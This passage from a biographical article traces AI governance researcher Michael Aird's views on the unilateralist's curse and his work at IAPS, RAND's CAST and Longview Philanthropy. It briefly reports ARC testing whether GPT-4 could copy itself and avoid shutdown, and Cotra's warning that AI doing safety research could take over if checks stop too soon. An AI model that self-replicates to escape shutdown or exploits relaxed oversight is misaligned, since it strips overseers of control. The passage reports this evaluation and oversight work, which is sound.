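He did not want everyone to do research, though, because treaties and new government agencies take years to set up and some people have to start before the situation is well understood. Action can also provide information. Someone who proposes an early version of a policy may learn that officials would never consider it, which saves researchers from studying its merits further.

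Aird's advice to check with others before acting came from an idea called the unilateralist's curse. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg considered a group of people who all want what is best and can each take some action alone. If they all rely on their own judgment, the action will happen more often than is best, because only one person has to overestimate its benefits.

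This example uses invented numbers, not Aird's. Ten well-meaning researchers each consider publishing something harmful, such as the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it would do good, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes. If they agreed to publish only when at least six were in favour, the chance of publication would fall to about one in 7,000.

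Aird suggested that anyone considering a step that is hard to reverse should first talk to other people who could take it, including some who tend to worry. He did not call for votes. Critics think the unilateralist's curse is a smaller problem than it looks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse has less effect on people who allow for their own fallibility, which is close to what Aird was asking people to do. Aird also saw a danger in too much caution, since if everyone who worries about the curse steps back, only less careful people will act.

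### How he chose what to work on

Aird wanted everyone able to build or use highly advanced AI to act responsibly, to have enough time for the necessary safety work, and to know that they had enough time. He therefore wanted there to be few such actors. He thought that one to three could plausibly reach an agreement and check that the others kept it, but that 20 would find this very hard. He would also have liked a slowdown, preferably later, when researchers would have more advanced systems to study and to help them.

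In 2023 Aird thought governments were not building advanced AI in any significant way, and he hoped they would not start. He did not want any new developer to join the race, and he was slightly more wary of a government than of a company. He did not fully explain why, but one route to catastrophe he described began with governments getting involved in a militarised way and then rushing. He also thought a country at war would take risks it would refuse in peacetime, as he believed the United States had with nuclear weapons. He would have welcomed a government laboratory that worked only on safety.

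To choose between projects, Aird started from the theories of victory described in the survey. A person or funder first decides how much effort each plan deserves. The plan most likely to succeed does not automatically get the most, because it may not need the help. They then work out which intermediate goals would advance or damage each plan, and which concrete actions would achieve those goals.

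Technology for tracking AI chips does well on this test, because both a US-led regime and an international one would need to know where the chips are. US controls on chip exports to China do less well. They keep more of the capacity to develop AI in the West, which helps a US-led regime, but they also increase tension with China, whose cooperation an international regime would probably need. Aird added that the controls might instead give the United States leverage to bring China into an agreement.

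Aird thought a treaty was less likely to succeed than efforts led by the companies. He still wanted some people to start working on treaties straight away, because a treaty needs years of preparation, whereas companies can change their practices quickly. He wanted that work to stop if the prospects looked worse in four years.

Convergence Analysis, his former employer, has made its own case for theories of victory. It starts from a desired end state in which existential risk from AI stays negligible indefinitely, or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. Aird also recommended starting from the opposite outcome, by writing down the steps that would lead to disaster and looking for ones to block, although he had done less of this himself. He did not expect anyone to put a number on every link between plans, goals and actions and calculate the best choice, though this is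 possible in principle. The numbers would mostly be guesses, and the method is more useful for exposing conflicts, as with the export controls.

He thought some popular choices were overrated. He considered preventing war between great powers clearly good, but doubted that newcomers would make much difference because the work was hard and many people already wanted to do it. He was sceptical of people who began a doctorate because they did not know what else to do, since they could do a lot in those four years. He also disliked how people rushed to whichever policy question was in the news, which he compared to primary school football, where everyone chases the ball and nobody is in position.

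Aird wanted people to spend years becoming expert in one of perhaps 50 useful subjects. He thought they should narrow the options to the best 25 or so, then choose mainly by personal fit. He encouraged research into why experts disagreed about particular goals. He also welcomed independent testing of AI models, and was very happy that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had checked whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

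In notes on the EA Forum in 2023, Aird said he thought people were also neglecting the question of how to prepare for a time when AI systems do most technical safety research. Governments might then achieve more by giving the best human researchers enough computing power to run huge numbers of AI assistants than by paying for more researchers. He suggested that someone spend between one and 20 hours looking into it. The question has since become central to the field. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to use AI more and more in their own safety work. She said that checking everything the systems produce slows the work down, but that stopping the checks too soon may give the systems the power to take over.

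## The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, RAND and Longview Philanthropy

In the second half of 2023, Rethink Priorities turned its AI governance team into a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The exact date is uncertain. Aird and Amanda El-Dakhakhni were still leading the team under its old name in the middle of the year, and Aird co-directed the institute until November, according to IAPS. The launch announcement, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, mentions work planned for 2024, so it probably came out around the time he stepped down. He stayed on as an adviser, and his later biographies also call him a co-founder.

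The institute's mission was to reduce risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI. It planned to publish research with concrete recommendations, and to help people in AI governance coordinate and bring new people into the field. Some of its research would follow long-term agendas, and some would be quick briefings for decision-makers. Part of the work would stay private.

IAPS started with three teams. The regulation team asked, for example, how the United States should set up an agency for advanced AI and how it could update the rules quickly while keeping them well informed. The team looked for lessons in how other industries are regulated. The compute governance team studied the effects of US chip export controls, a subject the group had already worked on at Rethink Priorities, and which changes to them would be feasible. The international team covered possible agreements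 on advanced AI, relations between China and the West, and policy within China.

### What kind of spinout IAPS is

IAPS has its own name, directors and research agenda, but it is not a separate charity. Its launch changed who ran the work from day to day, while Rethink Priorities remained legally responsible for it. As IAPS's fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities gives it a legal home, handles its administration and oversees it through the Rethink Priorities board. This was still the arrangement in April 2026, according to IAPS's *Governance*.

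Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which had commissioned the team's survey on intermediate goals, remained an important funder of the institute. It recommended a grant of $2,916,898 to IAPS for salaries, running costs and the development of researchers. In April 2024, it recommended another $828,049 for the same purposes, describing this as a follow-up to its January 2024 support, which was presumably the larger grant. The two grants total about $3.74 million, and both came after Aird had stepped down.

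IAPS refuses money from for-profit organisations and from any source it thinks might compromise its intellectual independence. This policy protects it from the companies whose conduct it studies, but less from dependence on a single foundation. A foundation can influence a think tank without giving instructions if the staff know their salaries depend on its next grant.

Peter Wildeford, another co-founder, served as chief advisory executive. In the second half of 2025 he became chief strategy officer, and Jenny Marron, who had worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department, became executive director. IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron* also announced El-Dakhakhni's appointment as head of the compute policy team. In 2026 the institute hired Leigh Nolan, who had 14 years of national security experience in the US government, as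 policy director (IAPS, *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director*).

These appointments fit a change of emphasis at the institute. According to IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, by November 2026 it was working on AI's connections to national security and geopolitics, and it wanted to protect innovation as well as manage risks. One of its featured papers, *Differential Automation*, sets out a strategy for directing enough AI-driven research towards safety and security. Aird had raised a similar question in his 2023 notes on safety research done by AI, but there is no sign that the notes prompted the paper.

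### RAND

Aird probably moved to RAND, a large American non-profit that does policy research for governments and other clients, at about the time he stepped down from IAPS. His earliest known title there was Technology and Security Policy Fellow. By August 2025 he was "Head of Talent at RAND Corporation", according to GovAI's *Team*, the staff list of the Centre for the Governance of AI. He almost certainly ran recruitment only for RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), where his other biographies place him, and not for the whole of RAND. When he left, he was an associate director of CAST.

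RAND built CAST on the first two centres in its division for global and emerging risks: the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats, and the Technology and Security Policy Center. According to MATS, Aird joined CAST's "predecessor" in its early months and helped CAST grow to more than 100 people. The predecessor was presumably the Technology and Security Policy Center, since his fellowship had the same name.

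CAST needs people from fields whose employers seldom recruit from one another. Some of its researchers work out how much computing power and electricity advanced AI needs, or how to secure AI systems against attackers. Others draft legal and policy options. Its biologists study how to detect new pathogens and how to prevent the creation of "mirror life". These potential organisms, built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, could endanger people, animals and plants. The centre also runs Canary, a project with the AI evaluation group METR to assess the risks of advanced models.

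A head of talent for such a centre has to compete with technology companies, universities and governments for people, and to judge candidates in subjects that no one person knows well. CAST draws on researchers from the rest of RAND and students at RAND's graduate school, and recruits externally in the United States and Europe. Most people can choose to work full-time or part-time. Aird had been writing about how to find and train researchers since his 2021 posts on the effective altruism "research pipeline", though those were about a much smaller movement. CAST is developing AI analysts to do its research faster and on a larger scale, which may eventually change whom it needs to hire.

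It is impossible to tell how much of CAST's growth was due to Aird. Longview and MATS describe it in almost the same words, so their biographies amount to one source, and "helped" could mean anything from running the hiring process to advising on it. The figure of 100 may include people who came from the Meselson Center, in which case some of the growth came from a merger. Interest in AI policy also rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, which would have made recruitment easier for anyone in the post.

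### The job at Longview

Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, helps major donors give to work on AI, nuclear weapons and other extreme risks. According to Longview, its staff introduce donors to experts, brief them on the risks and show them possible grants with the reasons for each. Donors pay nothing for this. Longview also runs its own funds, so it can make some grants directly.

Longview Philanthropy's *AI Programme Director* (2025) advertised for someone to lead its AI grantmaking. The director would set the strategy, manage the grantmakers and check that their recommendations were consistent and cost-effective. The director would also decide where the money for each grant should come from. One source was the private Frontier AI Fund, which had raised about $9 million since around December 2024. Another was the Emerging Challenges Fund, which anyone can give to. Longview could also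 recommend a project to an individual donor, who was free to turn it down.

The ideal candidate would know the main people and organisations in AI safety and be able to estimate the likely effects of a grant. They would plan carefully for the long term but change course quickly when the evidence changed. In its advertisement, Longview asked for only a basic grasp of how neural networks and AI chips work. This suited Aird, who had described himself in 2023 as a generalist and not a technical expert. Longview did not ask for grantmaking experience, though he had some from the EA Infrastructure Fund.

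In December 2025 Aird wrote on the EA Forum that he would soon join Longview as AI programme director. He had found the decision "tough and intensive" because he was very excited about his other options too, and he offered to discuss the pros and cons with people in the final rounds for other jobs at Longview. He advised people to apply readily for anything that might suit them very well, and to look into the details only once they had a work trial or an offer. His earlier post had urged people not to spend long deciding whether to apply. He later accepted that some readers had probably taken this too far, perhaps because they read only the title, but still thought the post had done more good than harm.

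### The scale of the work

Aird took over a growing team. Between early 2025 and January 2026, Longview went from four grantmakers to ten, six working on AI and four on nuclear weapons.

Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024. It has presented this figure both as its total for the year and, in Longview Philanthropy's *People Operations Associate* (2026), as the amount for AI safety alone, so the exact share for AI is unclear. Its target for 2026 was $200 million. It had directed roughly $100 million in total from 2018 to 2024, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*. By mid-2026 it considered itself on track to become the second-largest grantmaker in AI safety.

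Divided equally among ten grantmakers, $200 million would be $20 million each. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post recruiting for the AI teams at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, predicts that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. It describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but who depend on a tiny number of advisers to find and check projects. Coefficient Giving has an interest in making the shortage sound severe because it is recruiting, but Longview's own hiring suggests that the shortage is real.

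Aird's team at Longview Philanthropy was also recruiting. *US AI Policy Grantmaker* (2026) advertised one to three positions in US AI policy, which Longview called one of its main priorities, with a deadline of 11 June. The new hires would join Aird, Kendrea Beers and Aidan O'Gara, who leads the US policy grantmaking, preferably in Washington. Longview hoped for people who had worked in government, national security or politics and could build relationships across the political spectrum; Aird had already warned against partisan campaigns.

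Besides assessing applications, the new grantmakers could fill gaps they saw in the field by persuading an organisation to start a new team, looking for someone to found a new organisation, or publishing a call for proposals. Longview calls this active grantmaking and planned to do more of it in 2026.

This makes Aird's older worry about projects that backfire more pressing. Longview allows "very brief and rapid investigations" where they are warranted, and a quick investigation is more likely to miss the ways a project could backfire. Longview also expects grantmakers to discuss proposals with colleagues and outside experts, much as Aird recommended for any step that is hard to reverse. These discussions are a weaker check when Longview came up with the project and found its founder, because the people assessing the grant already have a stake in it.

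The team also works on subjects other than US policy. In 2025, before Aird arrived, Longview invited proposals on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into AI chips that could help enforce rules on their use. Longview also started a private fund for work on digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems could have experiences of their own. One of Aird's colleagues specialises in digital sentience, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Austin Smith*.

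Aird is harder to connect to particular grants. The Frontier AI Fund is private, and in June 2026 Longview offered to share details of its US policy work with strong applicants. His team's hiring gives a fair idea of its priorities, but not of how good its choices have been.

### Donors other than Open Philanthropy

Before he joined Longview, Aird advised donors informally. In an EA Forum comment from some time between July 2023 and December 2025, he offered to recommend organisations in AI governance and safety to anyone who wrote to him. He was confident that other donors were better suited than Open Philanthropy to fund some organisations that both he and Open Philanthropy's grantmakers considered good. He gave his own money to these organisations but did not name them in the comment.

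A good organisation may, for several reasons, be a poor fit for the field's largest funder. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, a Forum post by an adviser to another grant programme, estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation that Open Philanthropy advised. Good Ventures had stopped funding some kinds of work. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by America, and foundations are not allowed to contribute to political campaigns. Open Philanthropy was also short of staff, so it could easily miss small, new groups. The author guessed that organisations in the neglected categories had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get money in a recent grant round.

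Coefficient Giving makes a similar case, saying it can typically offer outside donors AI safety projects two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures would fund. The figure is partly a sales pitch to those donors, but it is also an unusual admission for a funder to make about its own grants.

Longview brings other donors' money into the field, but it is not fully independent of the main funder. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $15,162,840 towards Longview's running costs in *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* (2024), following earlier support in December 2023. Longview's donors can still choose projects that Coefficient Giving would not fund, but the staff who advise them free of charge have relied on its grants for a good part of their budget.

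### MATS and the Centre for the Governance of AI

Aird also sits on the board of MATS, which runs fellowships in which newer AI safety researchers work with experienced mentors. The Forum post on funding opportunities said MATS had a strong track record and suggested that donors pay for more places, though its author expected each additional place to do somewhat less good than the last. Aird therefore helps to oversee an organisation that raises money in the field where he directs grants. He would have a conflict of interest if MATS or IAPS applied to Longview.

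His connection with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is probably looser. GovAI studies how companies and governments should manage advanced AI, and trains researchers through temporary posts that sometimes lead to permanent ones. In its annual report for 2025, GovAI (2026) described research on how outsiders could check whether AI companies keep their safety commitments. Unlike IAPS, GovAI is a charity in its own right, with its own board.

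Aird is one of more than 20 GovAI affiliates, most of whom work mainly for other organisations, including Google DeepMind, universities and the British government's AI Security Institute. He was already an affiliate while at RAND. GovAI still listed him in November 2026, by then as Longview's AI programme director.
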